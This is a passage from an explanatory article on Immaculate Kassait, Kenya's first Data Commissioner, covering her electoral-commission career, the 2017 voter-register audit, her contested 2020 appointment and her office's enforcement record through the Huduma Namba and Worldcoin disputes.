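# Immaculate Kassait: from electoral administration to Kenya's first Data Commissioner

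## What did Immaculate Kassait do before becoming Data Commissioner?

Immaculate Kassait is a Kenyan lawyer who served as the country's first Data Commissioner. She headed the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which enforces the Data Protection Act 2019. Kassait took the oath of office on 16 November 2020, as Elias Okwara reported in *Kenya appoints its first ever data protection commissioner*. The Act allows a single six-year term, so hers ended in November 2026. Parliament has since approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as her successor, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2 December 2026).

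Before becoming Data Commissioner, Kassait spent about a decade as a director at the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC), which registers Kenya's voters and runs its elections. For at least part of that time, Kassait ran voter registration, which by 2017 had collected the names, identity numbers and fingerprints of more than 19 million people.

### What the Data Protection Act protects

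The Act came into force on 25 November 2019 and gives effect to the right to privacy in Article 31 of Kenya's Constitution. Kenya Law's official text of the *Data Protection Act* (2019) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes names, identity numbers, location data and online identifiers. A narrower class, sensitive personal data, includes health status, ethnic origin and biometric data such as fingerprints. Organisations must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and openly. They must collect only what they need for a stated purpose and keep it accurate. People have a right to know how an organisation will use their data, to see it, to object to its use, and to demand the correction or deletion of false or misleading entries.

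Most of these duties fall on data controllers and data processors. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. An electoral commission that takes voters' fingerprints is a controller, while a contractor that hosts the fingerprint database is a processor. (Kassait later told MPs that the ODPC oversees the IEBC and its contractors, according to Mount Kenya Times' *Immaculate Kassait addressing the committee members*.) Where a planned use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. In this written study, the organisation describes the processing and its purpose, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out safeguards. The organisation must submit the study sixty days before the processing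 starts and consult the Data Commissioner if the assessment indicates a high risk. The Act came years after the IEBC built its biometric register in 2012 and auditors examined it in 2017.

### Law, women's rights and election work

According to the official biography on ODPC's *Leadership* page, Kassait is an advocate of the High Court of Kenya and holds a law degree from Makerere University in Uganda, a postgraduate diploma from the Kenya School of Law, and a master's degree in business administration from United States International University Africa in Nairobi. The Act requires a Data Commissioner to hold a master's degree as well as a first degree in law, data science, information technology or a related field, so the business degree helped Kassait qualify for the post.

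Kassait worked for two non-governmental organisations before joining the electoral commission. She was a programme officer in the women's rights and advocacy programme at the Federation of Women Lawyers (FIDA-Kenya), according to the news site Khusoko. She also spent four years as programme manager at the Institute for Education in Democracy, a Kenyan organisation that works on elections, according to Itimu's *President Nominates Former IEBC Director Immaculate Kassait as Data Commissioner* (2020). Kassait also trained as a facilitator for BRIDGE, a training programme in democracy, governance and elections.

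William Kisang, who chaired the committee that vetted Kassait, told the National Assembly during its November 2020 debate on her nomination that she had over 17 years' experience in senior management, according to Mzalendo's copy of the parliamentary record, *Hansard Report* (2020). That figure looks generous, because her nine years at the IEBC and four at the Institute for Education in Democracy make 13, and the remainder would have to include more junior work such as her programme officer's post at FIDA-Kenya.

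### Two directorates at the IEBC

Kassait held two directorships at the IEBC. The directorate of voter registration and electoral operations had the larger logistical job. According to the organisation chart in IEBC's *Annual Report 2016-2017* (2017), its managers handled voter registration, the training of election staff, and logistics and planning. In 2016-2017, the commission sent 7,793 biometric kits to 24,613 registration centres for a month-long registration drive, opened centres in 103 prisons after a court order, and redrew the network of polling stations so that none served more than 700 voters. The number of stations rose from 31,983 in 2013 to 40,833.

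The directorate of voter education and partnerships dealt with the public and outside organisations. It had one manager for voter education and another for partnerships, and by 2020 its name also included communication. Voter education meant telling people how and where to register and vote. In 2016–17 the commission ran campaigns with a partner organisation, Uraia, to register young people, and credited those campaigns with raising the youth share from 46 to 51 percent.

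Press accounts from 2020 differ on which post Kassait held last. Capital FM's *House to consider reports on Data Commissioner ambassadorship nominations* (2020), published on 5 November, lists her as director of voter education, after nine years at the agency. Capital FM's *Kassait to be sworn in as Data Commissioner after House approval* (2020), published a day later, lists her as director of voter registration. Mwananchi's *Uhuru nominates IEBC official for data protection job* gives both titles as her current one. Only Khusoko gives a clear sequence, with nine years in voter registration followed by voter education from 2019. Anthony Oluoch, an MP, dated the voter education post to 2013.

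The IEBC's annual report lists Kassait as director of voter registration and electoral operations in 2016–17, and Rasi Masudi as director of voter education and partnerships. Kassait therefore ran registration before the 2017 election. The move to voter education in 2019 is plausible, since several other accounts also give it as Kassait's last post, but only Khusoko gives the date. Oluoch's date could also be right if Kassait held the education post twice.

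The length of service is uncertain for a similar reason. Connected Kenya's *Immaculate Kassait*, a government conference biography, gives "close to 11 years" as an IEBC director. The IEBC dates only from 2011, so 11 years by 2020 is possible only if the count includes the interim commission that preceded it, which began work in 2009. The Star's *MPs vet Data Commissioner nominee Immaculate Kassait* (2020) likewise assigns all nine years to the registration post, but nine years there before a move in 2019 would also have started before the IEBC existed. The simplest reading is that she spent nine years at the IEBC in total, across both directorates, and that some reporters assigned them all to one.

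### Biometric registration and the distrust of the register

Kassait's directorate maintained a voter register that had been built from scratch. After the disputed presidential election of 2007, Kenya disbanded its old electoral commission and discarded the existing register as incomplete and inaccurate. The interim commission registered 12.5 million voters in 2010, mostly on paper forms for machine scanning, with an electronic pilot in 18 constituencies. In 2012 the IEBC began again with biometric voter registration. According to the IEBC's *Voter Registration Manual*, it registered 14,388,781 voters in 30 days, using 15,000 kits across 24,614 centres.

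Applicants brought a national identity card or a valid passport to a registration centre. An official entered their particulars and used the kit to capture their physical features, which the manual lists as retina, fingerprints and facial image. The commission compiled the entries into a preliminary register and opened it for inspection so that people could correct errors and lodge objections. It then produced the final list, the Principal Register of Voters. Fingerprints were meant to make it harder for one person to register under two names, and to let officials check on polling day that the person at the desk was the person in the register. For the 2017 election, the IEBC introduced a new system for both tasks, the Kenya Integrated Elections Management System (KIEMS), which the Supreme Court of Kenya described in *Kenya full judgment of the Supreme Court*.

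The technology did not end the political dispute over the register. In 2013 Uhuru Kenyatta beat Raila Odinga by 833,887 votes but avoided a run-off by only about 8,000, so even a small share of false entries could have mattered. The opposition blamed its loss partly on the lack of a credible register, according to Nation's *Clerical errors to blame for tainted voters register*. Many Kenyans also remembered the allegations of ballot stuffing in 2007 and the violence that followed. In 2016, two weeks of protests against the IEBC led to a deal between the governing party and the opposition. The commissioners left office, and Parliament amended the election laws to require an independent audit of the register. The accounting firm KPMG, which carried out the audit, listed a "history of mistrust of the Commission" among the reasons for the work in its slides on the method, *Independent Audit of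 the Register of Voters* (2017).

### KPMG's audit of 2017

KPMG checked all 19,646,673 records in the voter register against data from other state agencies: 25,323,059 national identity records, 1,291,576 passport records and a list of 435,175 deaths. It looked up each voter's document number in the identity and passport files, compared the name, sex and date of birth, and then searched the register for people on the list of deaths. It also looked for duplicates and for entries without fingerprints. The IEBC published the results in its *Report on Audit of the Register of Voters* (2017) on 9 June 2017, two months before the election.

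| KPMG's finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Identity card details absent from the national identity data | 171,476 |
| Passport details absent from the passport data | 17,523 |
| Duplicate, missing or invalid document details | 264,242 |
| Voters who had registered with both an identity card and a passport | 2,610 |
| Records without fingerprint images | 5,427 |
| Dead people whose identity number and name matched an entry | 92,277 |

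KPMG could not find the 171,476 identity numbers in the data it received. Press reports called them invalid, but a mistyped digit would have the same effect as a fictitious voter. The 264,242 records included obvious input errors, such as digits where a name should be. KPMG also counted 2,900,089 inconsistencies in names, dates of birth and sex among voters whose document numbers were valid. Almost two thirds of these were in names. KPMG thought clerical error could explain many of the irregularities. A sample test found that the biometric data was of good quality, with few exceptions.

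KPMG's estimate of 1,037,260 further dead voters, separate from the 92,277 matches, drew the most attention. Civil registration officials expected 1,534,009 adult deaths between November 2012 and December 2016, but families had registered only 621,832 of them. KPMG received a list of 435,175 deaths at all ages, of which only 196,988 had enough detail to compare with the register. By KPMG's count, this left 424,844 registered adult deaths without usable records and 912,177 unregistered ones, or 1,337,021 in all. KPMG assumed that 77.58 percent of these people had been voters, which gave its estimate.

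That percentage is the number of entries in the 2017 register divided by the number of national identity records. It is probably too high for people who died earlier in the period, because about five million voters joined the register after 2013, and someone who died in 2014 could not have registered in 2016 or 2017. KPMG found matches for 92,277 of the 196,988 usable death records, or 47 percent. At that rate the estimate would fall to about 626,000. But that rate may be too low, because a misspelt name would hide a true match. Either way, there were many dead voters on the register, and nobody knew exactly how many. The Nation added to the confusion by reporting that 435,157 people confirmed dead were still on the register. The IEBC's nearly identical figure, 435,175, was the number of entries in the list of deaths.

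The IEBC accepted the findings and promised to delete the 92,277 matched entries at once, correct the inconsistent details, and check the irregular records against the original forms before removing anyone. Gerald Kasimu of KPMG warned that officials could remove a living voter who had merely reported a relative's death, because the reporter's identity number sometimes ended up on the death record, Capital FM reported. In its annual report, the commission recorded 86,401 deletions of deceased voters and a certified register of 19,611,423 voters. It also wrote that KPMG had found the register's accuracy to be within the range accepted by international standards.

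The commission relied on technology to deal with the dead voters it could not identify. Its chairman, Wafula Chebukati, conceded that the register "cannot be completely rid of deceased persons" but argued that the KIEMS devices would stop anyone from voting in their place, as Nation's *Names of the dead to remain in electoral register after audit* reported. KPMG had recommended biometrics as the main way to identify voters on polling day for the same reason. The defence was reasonable, but it depended on the devices working everywhere and could not cover the 5,427 voters without fingerprints, which is why a possible manual backup became controversial.

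The August 2017 election did not restore confidence. On 1 September the Supreme Court annulled Kenyatta's victory, citing irregularities and illegalities, and ordered a fresh presidential election within 60 days, according to a Kenya Law case summary. The judgment covered the presidential election as a whole and was not a ruling on the register, but it made the commission's assurances less credible. The European Union's observer mission later recommended making the IEBC more independent and accountable and improving its information technology arrangements.

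It is hard to say how much responsibility Kassait bears for these problems. Chebukati and the chief executive, Ezra Chiloba, signed the IEBC's account of the audit, which named no director. Of KPMG's 282 recommendations, 55 concerned the registration, transfer and updating of voters, the core work of Kassait's directorate. Others concerned the security of the database, and the IEBC had a separate directorate for information technology. The gaps in the death records arose at another agency. The Commonwealth Lawyers Association's biography, *Immaculate Kassait*, credits her with the database of 19.6 million voters and describes her as the first woman to run voter registration at the commission. It would be odd to give a director credit for the size of the register but no share of responsibility for its errors. Still, the published figures do not separate the effects of a director's decisions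 from clerks' typing mistakes. Her responsibility became a point of contention in 2020, when opponents of her nomination cited the audit against it.

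## How was Kassait chosen, and why was the choice contested?

Kassait competed for the post twice in 2020 because a court halted the first recruitment on the morning of the interviews. In the second recruitment, the Public Service Commission (PSC) ranked her first. President Uhuru Kenyatta then nominated her, and every MP who spoke in the National Assembly supported her. The only written objection came from ICJ-Kenya, the Kenyan section of the International Commission of Jurists, which promotes the rule of law. It cited KPMG's audit of the voter register to argue that she was unsuitable to protect personal data.

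### The route to the post

The Data Protection Act divides the choice among the PSC, the President and the National Assembly. Once the PSC learns of a vacancy, it has seven days to invite applications. Within 21 days of receiving them, it must check them, publish the names of the applicants and the shortlist, hold open interviews, and send the President three names in order of merit. The President nominates one person and appoints them if the National Assembly approves. The Act does not require the President to nominate the PSC's first choice.

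Besides the two degrees, a candidate needs at least ten years of "knowledge and relevant experience" and must meet the integrity standards in Chapter Six of the Constitution. The Act does not define "relevant" or require previous work in data protection, so a career in election administration could count.

A separate law, the *Public Appointments (Parliamentary Approval) Act* (Kenya Law, 2011), governs the parliamentary stage. A committee gives the public at least seven days' notice and then questions the nominee on education, experience, integrity and background. Anyone may contest the nomination by giving the Clerk of the House evidence in a sworn written statement. MPs must consider how the nominee was selected and whether he or she meets the legal requirements and has the abilities the job needs. If Parliament does not approve or reject the nominee in time, he or she is considered approved.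 The successful candidate then swears to carry out the duties "faithfully and honestly" and not to disclose without authority what he or she learns in office.

### How far the law protects the Data Commissioner

The Act directs the Data Commissioner to act independently. The single six-year term supports that independence, since a commissioner who cannot seek reappointment has less reason to please the President. The Act also protects the commissioner and staff from personal liability for work done in good faith. The Salaries and Remuneration Commission, not a minister, advises on their pay.

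A commissioner loses the post by dying, resigning, or being sentenced to more than six months in prison without the option of a fine. A commissioner can also be removed for physical or mental incapacity, breach of Chapter Six, bankruptcy, incompetence or gross misconduct. Anyone may complain to the PSC on one of these grounds. If the complaint has a proper basis, the PSC investigates and makes a recommendation to the Cabinet Secretary, the minister responsible for information and communication technology (ICT). The commissioner must first receive written reasons and a chance to answer them. This gives the commissioner more protection than dismissal at will, but the Act provides no independent tribunal and does not specify what the minister must do with the recommendation.

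The same minister has several other powers over the office. The commissioner must consult the minister before creating directorates, and sends the annual budget estimates and the annual report to Parliament through the minister. Only the minister can make regulations under the Act. The office's money comes mainly from the National Assembly. These arrangements are weaknesses in a regulator that has to supervise government departments. Kisang, who chaired the committee that vetted Kassait, told MPs that the committee wanted the office separated from the ICT ministry the following year to prevent interference.

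### Two recruitment rounds

The PSC did not advertise the post until 25 March 2020, four months after the Act took effect. The seven-day limit for advertising starts only when someone notifies the PSC of the vacancy, and the Act sets no deadline for doing so. More than 206 people applied, and Kassait was one of ten on the shortlist published in *State Shortlists 10 Data Protection Commissioner Candidates for a July Appointment* (Abuya, 2020).

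Interviews began on 7 July, but Justice Hellen Wasilwa of the labour court suspended them that morning. Nation.Africa's *Labour court suspends interviews for new data commissioner position* reported that she did so at the request of Adrian Kamotho, a lawyer who had applied for the job but was not shortlisted. Kamotho argued that the PSC had missed the 21-day limit, had not explained how it chose the shortlist, and had refused to release the minutes. He also alleged that it was trying to steer the job to "a particular candidate". Kamotho had an obvious interest in restarting the recruitment, but his point about the deadline was strong. Applications closed on 14 April, so the 21 days ended on 5 May, nine weeks before the interviews.

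The court never ruled on these claims, including the allegation of favouritism. In late July Kamotho and the PSC filed an agreement to begin again "in accordance with the law", according to Mwanaspoti's *PSC shortlists 12 candidates for data commissioner post*. The second round moved much faster, as the dates in Khusoko's *Twelve shortlisted for data protection commissioner post* (2020) show.

| | First round | Second round |
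|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 25 March 2020 | 18 August 2020 |
| Closing date | 14 April | 8 September |
| Applications | More than 206 | 126 |
| Shortlisted candidates | 10 | 12 |
| Interviews | 7 July, suspended that day | 21 and 22 September |
| Days from closing date to first interview | 84 | 13 |

Some later reports mixed up the two rounds. For example, TechMoran's *Immaculate Kassait nominated as Kenya’s first Data Commissioner* gives ten shortlisted candidates from 126 applicants, combining the first round's shortlist with the second round's applicants.

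Most candidates on the first shortlist reappeared on the second. Kassait's rivals included John Walubengo, a member of the national taskforce on data protection, and Rose Mambo, who had run the state's central share depository for 12 years. Walubengo's background was closer to the subject of the Act, while Kassait had managed a very large collection of personal data. The PSC ranked her first of the three candidates it sent to the President, and the MP Wilberforce Oundo said she had beaten two men.

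*Kenya's First Data Protection Commissioner Now Nominated* (Acharya, 2020) reports that Kenyatta nominated Kassait on 13 October. The committee had 14 days to report, a limit Parliament has since raised to 28. The Speaker, Justin Muturi, warned that the period would run out during a short recess and told the committee it could ask for more time. The committee held its hearing on 28 October and tabled its report on 3 November, two days before the vote.

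The government also needed a commissioner for the Huduma Namba, its national digital identity scheme. The High Court had temporarily halted the scheme, partly because Kenya had no data protection law and no Data Commissioner, Capital FM reported. The state had already registered at least 38 million people for it. Kenyatta accepted his own card at a national celebration in October, before MPs had voted on Kassait, and Kisang told the House that approving her would allow the government to issue cards to other Kenyans. On the day of the vote, the majority whip also tabled rules on the identity scheme and on data protection in civil registration. The interior ministry had written these rules, which covered its own records, before anyone held the post of commissioner.

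### What Kassait promised at the hearing

According to Parliament of Kenya's *House Committee Vets a First Data Commissioner in Kenya*, the committee asked Kassait how she would keep the new office independent, handle the Huduma Namba data, and deal with Facebook, Twitter, Amazon and Google. She called for an extensive regulatory framework to strengthen the office's independence. Capital FM quoted her promise to put regulations in place and make Kenya Africa's second "trailblazer" in data protection, after Ghana. She could draft and press for such regulations, but the minister had to make them.

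Kassait also favoured self-regulation, in which companies police their own handling of data with the regulator's oversight. Jonah Mwangi, a committee member, told MPs that she preferred this to constant punishment in the courts and planned to work with banks and mobile phone operators. The promise was modest, because promoting self-regulation is one of the office's duties under the Act. Its success depended on how readily she used her other powers against companies that did not cooperate. Samuel Atandi, another MP, wanted her to be "bold" with multinationals that, he alleged, had sold Kenyans' information.

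After Kassait took office, Okwara reported that she had promised to hold companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter to Kenyan law. The Act gave her a legal basis to do so, because it covers organisations outside Kenya that process the data of people in the country. But it caps a fine at five million shillings or one percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower, so even the largest company could not be fined more than five million shillings.

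Her most practical promise was to have the office running within a year. Kisang said that she would hire directors with knowledge of ICT and data science, fields in which she had no degree, and that she would resign from the IEBC to avoid a conflict of interest. Resigning would end her duty to the commission as an employee, but it would still be difficult for her to investigate former colleagues or judge a register that her own directorate had helped to build.

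### ICJ-Kenya's objection

Two organisations and one individual sent the committee written views by 26 October. Kisang described these views in the debate of 5 November, according to Parliament of Kenya's *The Hansard* (2020). ICJ-Kenya opposed Kassait. The record misnames it as the International Court of Justice, a United Nations court. Ahmed Issack Hassan, a former chair of the IEBC, supported her, as did FIDA-Kenya, whose executive director, Anne Ireri, wrote on its behalf.

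According to Anthony Oluoch, who seconded the motion to approve Kassait, ICJ-Kenya challenged her suitability based on KPMG's audit, which he summarised as finding that the IEBC had mishandled data. He also mentioned a claim that the commission had worked with the state to subvert an election, but he offered no evidence for it and described it as a claim about the IEBC, not directly about Kassait.

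Kassait replied that ICJ-Kenya had not shown her "personal culpability" and that its memorandum implicated the IEBC as a body. The committee accepted this. Kisang also said that the memorandum "did not meet the requirements", but did not explain which ones. He may have meant that it lacked the sworn form the law prescribes, or that its evidence was too weak. A defect of form would have no bearing on whether the complaint was right.

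Hassan and FIDA-Kenya praised Kassait's competence and dedication. Both knew her work firsthand, which gives their views some value, but neither was a detached judge. FIDA-Kenya had once employed her, and Hassan had led the commission whose record was in dispute, so criticism of its register reflected on him too.

### Did the audit count against her?

Errors in a voter register do not show that anyone misused its data, for example by selling voters' details, passing them to a political party without authority, or altering entries to help a candidate. KPMG set out to verify the register's accuracy and attributed most of the errors to data entry by registration officers, according to The Standard's *Voters audit report blames voter registration officers*.

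The audit is still relevant to data protection, because accuracy is one of the duties in the Act. The errors could not have breached the Act, which did not yet exist in 2017, but a record of managing inaccurate data bears on whether someone should enforce that duty against others.

KPMG's review also covered database controls and security. KICTANet's *KPMG Report Exposes Major Security Gaps in Register* (2017), a member's July 2017 post to a Kenyan technology mailing list, shares a press report that the auditors had found at least ten security loopholes through which an intruder could add, delete or change voters' records. If the press report was accurate, these loopholes were a more serious data protection failing than the misspelt names, because they put every voter's details at risk. However, they are not evidence that anyone tampered with the register, and another directorate was responsible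 for information technology.

Kassait's own responsibility is harder to judge. "Personal culpability" is a sensible test for misconduct, because no one should lose a post when colleagues break the law. As Kisang and Oluoch described its case, ICJ-Kenya had not tied Kassait to any wrongful act. Robert Pukose, an MP, similarly said that one individual does not run an institution.

But besides her own conduct, a director is responsible for how her staff work, including whether they are properly trained, whether anyone checks their entries, and how quickly they correct mistakes. Kassait's directorate was much more closely connected to registration clerks' typing errors than to the counting of votes. Mwangi's defence, that she "was in voter registration" and so had not bungled the elections, addresses a charge of rigging the results but is a poor response to an audit of voter registration.

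The law on public appointments required MPs to consider ability as well as integrity. The useful questions were what Kassait knew about the errors, when she knew it, and what she did. Oluoch said that the committee had asked about her specific roles at the IEBC, but neither he nor any other speaker told the House what she had said about these points. Based on the case MPs heard, the committee was right to reject an accusation of personal wrongdoing, but it gave the House much less reason to dismiss the doubt about her management.

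### Approval despite reservations

Three MPs voiced doubts about Kassait in the debate but supported her anyway. Owen Baya said his party had told him that she bungled the election through her handling of IEBC data, but he gave no evidence. He thought KPMG's report raised doubts about her ability to withstand political pressure, and advised her to be stronger than she had been at the commission.

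Atandi had planned to oppose her because she had worked at what he called the "discredited IEBC", but he changed his mind after listening to Kisang and Oluoch. Oundo compared the commission to a catch of fish in which one rotten fish puts buyers off the rest, and found it "practically impossible to believe that she emerged without blemish" from two disputed elections. By the end of his speech, he considered her guilty only by association and likened her new job to Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus.

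These speeches show how widely distrust of the IEBC had spread, but they add nothing to the evidence against Kassait. MPs did not examine that evidence much further. Several spent their time welcoming a woman as the first holder of the post, and Atandi objected that the office was for everyone. Two members asked to end the debate because all the speakers agreed. The House approved the nomination without a recorded count of votes.

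Kassait took the oath before the Chief Registrar of the Judiciary on 16 November, nine days short of a year after the Act came into force. In a law firm note to clients, *Appointment of the First Data Commissioner in Kenya*, Mulika, Othero and Bor (2020) wrote that the Act could now be enforced and that her first task would be to appoint staff.

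## How did Kassait build the regulator, and how did it use its powers?

Kassait started work in November 2020 without general regulations to implement the law she had to enforce. Her office began with fewer than ten employees, many on loan from other state agencies, in rooms that the Communications Authority of Kenya provided, as Wakoba reported in *ODPC Immaculate Kassait Exits After Six Years* (2026). By mid-2025 it had roughly 100 employees, and by January 2026 it had registered more than 15,000 organisations, though it fined very few of them. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates on the Constitution, won the main court orders in the disputes over the Huduma Namba and Worldcoin's iris scans.

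### Regulations, staff and regional offices

Kassait gave a status report on her first 100 days in February 2021, according to photo captions on the ODPC website. That October, ODPC (2021) listed its output so far in a draft strategic plan: a brand identity, a working website, and drafts of guidelines on consent and on impact assessments, a complaints manual and a service charter. Kassait had promised MPs a year earlier that the office would be running within a year, but almost all the substantive documents were still drafts.

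The Act leaves much of its detail to regulations. Kassait chaired the taskforce that drafted three sets of them, according to her ODPC profile. One set requires qualifying organisations to register with the office. Another sets out how people can complain and how the office enforces its decisions. The third, the general regulations, adds detail to the Act's rules on people's rights and organisations' duties.

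The first strategic plan (ODPC, 2024) covered the financial years 2022/23 to 2024/25 and divided the work among four directorates: corporate services; compliance; complaints, investigations and enforcement; and research, policy and strategy. Only one of the ten senior managers serving under Kassait in June 2025 had been appointed before June 2022, according to the ODPC annual report bound with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. Some may have replaced earlier managers, but the dates suggest that Kassait had little senior help for her first year and a half. John Walubengo, one of her rivals for the commissioner's post, became her deputy for registration and compliance in October 2024.

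The office also opened branches outside the capital. By January 2024 it had branches in Nairobi, Mombasa and Kisumu, according to Pulse Live's *Data Protection Commissioner unveils AI tool to engage Kenyans on data privacy* (2024). It opened offices in Eldoret, Nyeri and Machakos in the year to June 2025. ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026) lists seven regional offices in April 2026, including one in Nakuru, and desks in nine Huduma Centres, which offer several government services in one place. Kassait had counted Garissa as an eighth office in January 2026, but the bulletin lists only a desk there.

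### Registering the organisations that hold data

To register, an organisation opens an account on the office's website, states whether it is a controller, a processor or both, describes its work, uploads proof of identity and pays a fee. The office can see from the register who handles personal data and whom to contact when something goes wrong. Some institutions resisted at first. According to Capital FM, Kassait recalled that they answered the regulator's early letters by asking "Who are you?"

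The register grew quickly after a slow start. It had just over 3,000 entries in January 2024 and more than 11,000 by July 2025, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya strengthens data governance with new ODPC strategic plan*. But in 2024–25 the office registered 6,965 organisations, short of its target of 10,000, and blamed applicants who were slow to answer its comments.

The office also inspects organisations and reviews their impact assessments, because registration does not show that an organisation treats data properly. In 2024–25 it reviewed 76 impact assessments and carried out 46 audits and inspections, 31 in the public sector and 15 in the private sector. It had planned 50, and said it fell short because some private organisations could not afford the accredited auditors who did the work. This is a poor arrangement for a regulator, because a company with something to hide has a good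 reason to say it cannot afford an audit.

### The budget

The office had a budget of 860.3 million shillings in 2024–25. The government supplied 810.3 million, and registration fees and other internal income supplied the remaining 50 million. The government's share still came through the State Department for ICT, although the committee that vetted Kassait in 2020 had wanted to separate the office from the ICT ministry. Kassait complained in the annual report that the Treasury released this money late, which delayed the office's work.

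The office spent 204.8 million shillings on salaries and other staff costs. Excluding those costs, it spent 149.3 million on advertising, printing and publicity and 42.1 million on investigations and enforcement. Heavy spending on publicity was arguably justified, since people cannot complain about the breach of a right they do not know about. But a shortage of money limited the national awareness programme to 22 of Kenya's 47 counties.

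The Auditor-General gave the accounts a clean opinion but found that the office had broken two laws unrelated to data protection. It had no climate change unit, and only two of its employees, about two percent, had disabilities, when the law requires at least five percent. The estimate of roughly 100 staff comes from this percentage. Kenya News Agency (2025) reported that Kassait put the cost of the next strategic plan, for 2025–2029, at 12.64 billion shillings. That would average about 2.5 billion shillings a year, about three times the 2024–25 budget.

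### A complaint from receipt to appeal

Kevin Kiprotich Rono asked SBM Bank Kenya to stop processing his data, but the bank kept sending him information, as Ndungu recounted in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC 2024 Determinations report* (2025). A customer in this position can file a complaint on the ODPC website. The complaints directorate then investigates, and the Data Commissioner has ninety days to reach a decision, called a determination. The two sides can also settle through negotiation, mediation or conciliation.

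If the complaint succeeds, the Data Commissioner can order the organisation to pay compensation. She can also issue an enforcement notice requiring it to fix the problem, and if it ignores the notice, she can fine it through a penalty notice. Anyone who faces such action can appeal to the High Court. People with complaints about civil registration records, such as those behind identity cards, complain first to the agency that holds the record and can then appeal to the Data Commissioner.

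It is unclear how often the office ends up in court. The 2024–25 annual report says in one place that the office was involved in no court cases that year, and in another that its lawyers handled 89 litigation matters. The first statement is hard to believe, because the accounts record 24.7 million shillings in legal expenses.

### How the office resolved complaints

The office has published running totals several times. The table combines Wakoba's figures for the first strategic plan, the figures Kassait entered in ODPC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) for an international competition, and those she gave to Capital FM in January 2026.

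| Total since the office began | First strategic plan | 31 May 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 6,817 | 7,611 | 9,061 |
| Determinations | 195 | 247 | 357 |
| Settlements between the parties | not given | 52 | 84 |
| Compensation orders | not given | 134 | 184 |
| Enforcement notices | 100 | 112 | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 12 | 19 | 20 |

Kassait reported that the office had resolved 7,497 complaints by 31 May 2025, or 98.5 percent. But it had made only 247 determinations and brokered 52 settlements, which together equal about four percent of the complaints it called resolved. A single determination may cover several complaints, but the office must have closed most of the others another way, and the totals do not show whether those complainants got what they wanted. The office cited Ndungu's complaint against a credit company, Zumaradi Capital, as an example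 of a settlement, but she doubted that it was one.

People who did obtain a determination fared better, with about one compensation order for every two determinations. Compensation also became much more common than fines. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the office issued 50 more compensation orders but only one more penalty notice. That shift suits complainants because compensation, unlike a fine, goes to the person harmed.

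The annual report gives the number of penalty notices for 2024–25 as seven in the text and 20 in a table. The higher figure cannot be right for a single year, because the office had issued only 19 between its creation and the end of May 2025, and at least four of those dated from 2022 and 2023. The table probably counts all notices issued since the office was created.

### The limit on fines and the first penalties

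The Act limits fines to five million shillings or one percent of turnover, whichever is lower, so small firms risk a much larger share of their turnover than large ones do. The maximum fine stops rising once turnover reaches 500 million shillings. A small firm with a turnover of 20 million shillings can be fined up to 200,000 shillings, or one percent of its turnover. A multinational with a turnover of 100 billion shillings can be fined at most five million, or 0.005 percent.

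Kassait's office issued its first penalty notice in December 2022, two years after she took the oath. It fined Oppo Kenya, the local arm of the Chinese phone maker, the full five million shillings (about $41,000). Oppo had used a person's photograph on Instagram without consent and then failed to comply with an enforcement notice.

In September 2023 the office fined three more organisations a total of 9.375 million shillings. A school was fined about 4.5 million and a digital lender 2.975 million, which leaves about 1.9 million for the third. Their breaches included processing personal data without consent and failing to notify people adequately. The school's fine was close to Oppo's. If the turnover limit applied to the school, it would have needed an annual turnover of at least about 450 million shillings for the fine to be lawful.

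Fines are also harder to collect than to impose. In 2024–25 the office received 754,454 shillings in fines and penalties, less than a sixth of the Oppo fine alone. By May 2025 it had recommended 20 prosecutions. Prosecution could matter more to a large company's managers than a fine, because offences under the Act can carry up to ten years in prison, Capital FM reported.

### The Huduma Namba case

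The national identity scheme tested Kassait's independence within two days of her oath. In January 2020, the High Court had ruled that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates for the scheme was unconstitutional, and that the government could use the other data only after putting proper rules in place. On 18 November 2020, the interior minister, Fred Matiang'i, and the ICT minister, Joe Mucheru, launched the Huduma Card. Their press statement listed Kassait's swearing-in among the requirements the government had met.

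The Katiba Institute and Yash Pal Ghai, a law professor who had registered in the scheme, went to court within days. They argued that the government had to do a data protection impact assessment before issuing any cards. The government had collected most of the data in 2019, before the Act came into force, so the main question was whether the Act applied to data collected before then. The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021) sets out the arguments and the ruling.

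Kassait took part as an interested party and opposed the application. She argued that Ghai and the institute should have complained to her office before going to court, and that the court therefore had no power to hear them. She also argued that the Act applied only from the date it came into force.

Justice Ngaah ruled on 14 October 2021 that Kassait could not hold the applicants to the Act's complaints procedure while denying that the Act covered the data they were complaining about. He agreed with her that Ghai, whose data the scheme held, should have used the procedure. But the Katiba Institute had no personal data in the scheme and so could not complain to her, and he held that it could sue in the public interest.

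The judge then held that the Act applied retrospectively to the 2019 collection because the constitutional right to privacy predated the Act. He said the state had put "the cart before the horse" by collecting the data before assessing the impact. He quashed the decision to roll out the cards and ordered the government to conduct an impact assessment before processing the data and issuing cards.

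Kassait's first argument was respectable. The judge partly agreed with it, and a new regulator has good reason to want complaints to come to it first. Her second argument is much harder to defend, because it meant the Act would not have required the state to assess the risks to the millions of people it had already registered. She was also opposing a case that sought to enforce one of her office's main tools for supervising the government.

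### Worldcoin

Worldcoin, a digital identity project from the company Tools for Humanity, scanned Kenyans' irises and paid them in cryptocurrency tokens. It had registered as a data controller under the Act, and in 2023 large crowds queued for its scans at the Kenyatta International Convention Centre, a state-owned venue in Nairobi. Nation's *You've failed Kenyans, MPs tell Data Commissioner Immaculate Kassait over Worldcoin saga* put the payment at 7,000 shillings a person.

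About three weeks later, the National Assembly's ICT committee told Kassait that she had failed Kenyans. Its members asked why her office had not checked the company's background and who had let it use a government building. Shakeel Shabir, an MP, accused her of shifting responsibility. Kassait replied that her office had ordered Worldcoin by letter to stop collecting data. She said she had not known about its activities at the centre until the queues caused an outcry, and that she did not know who had authorised the venue or how many people had signed up.

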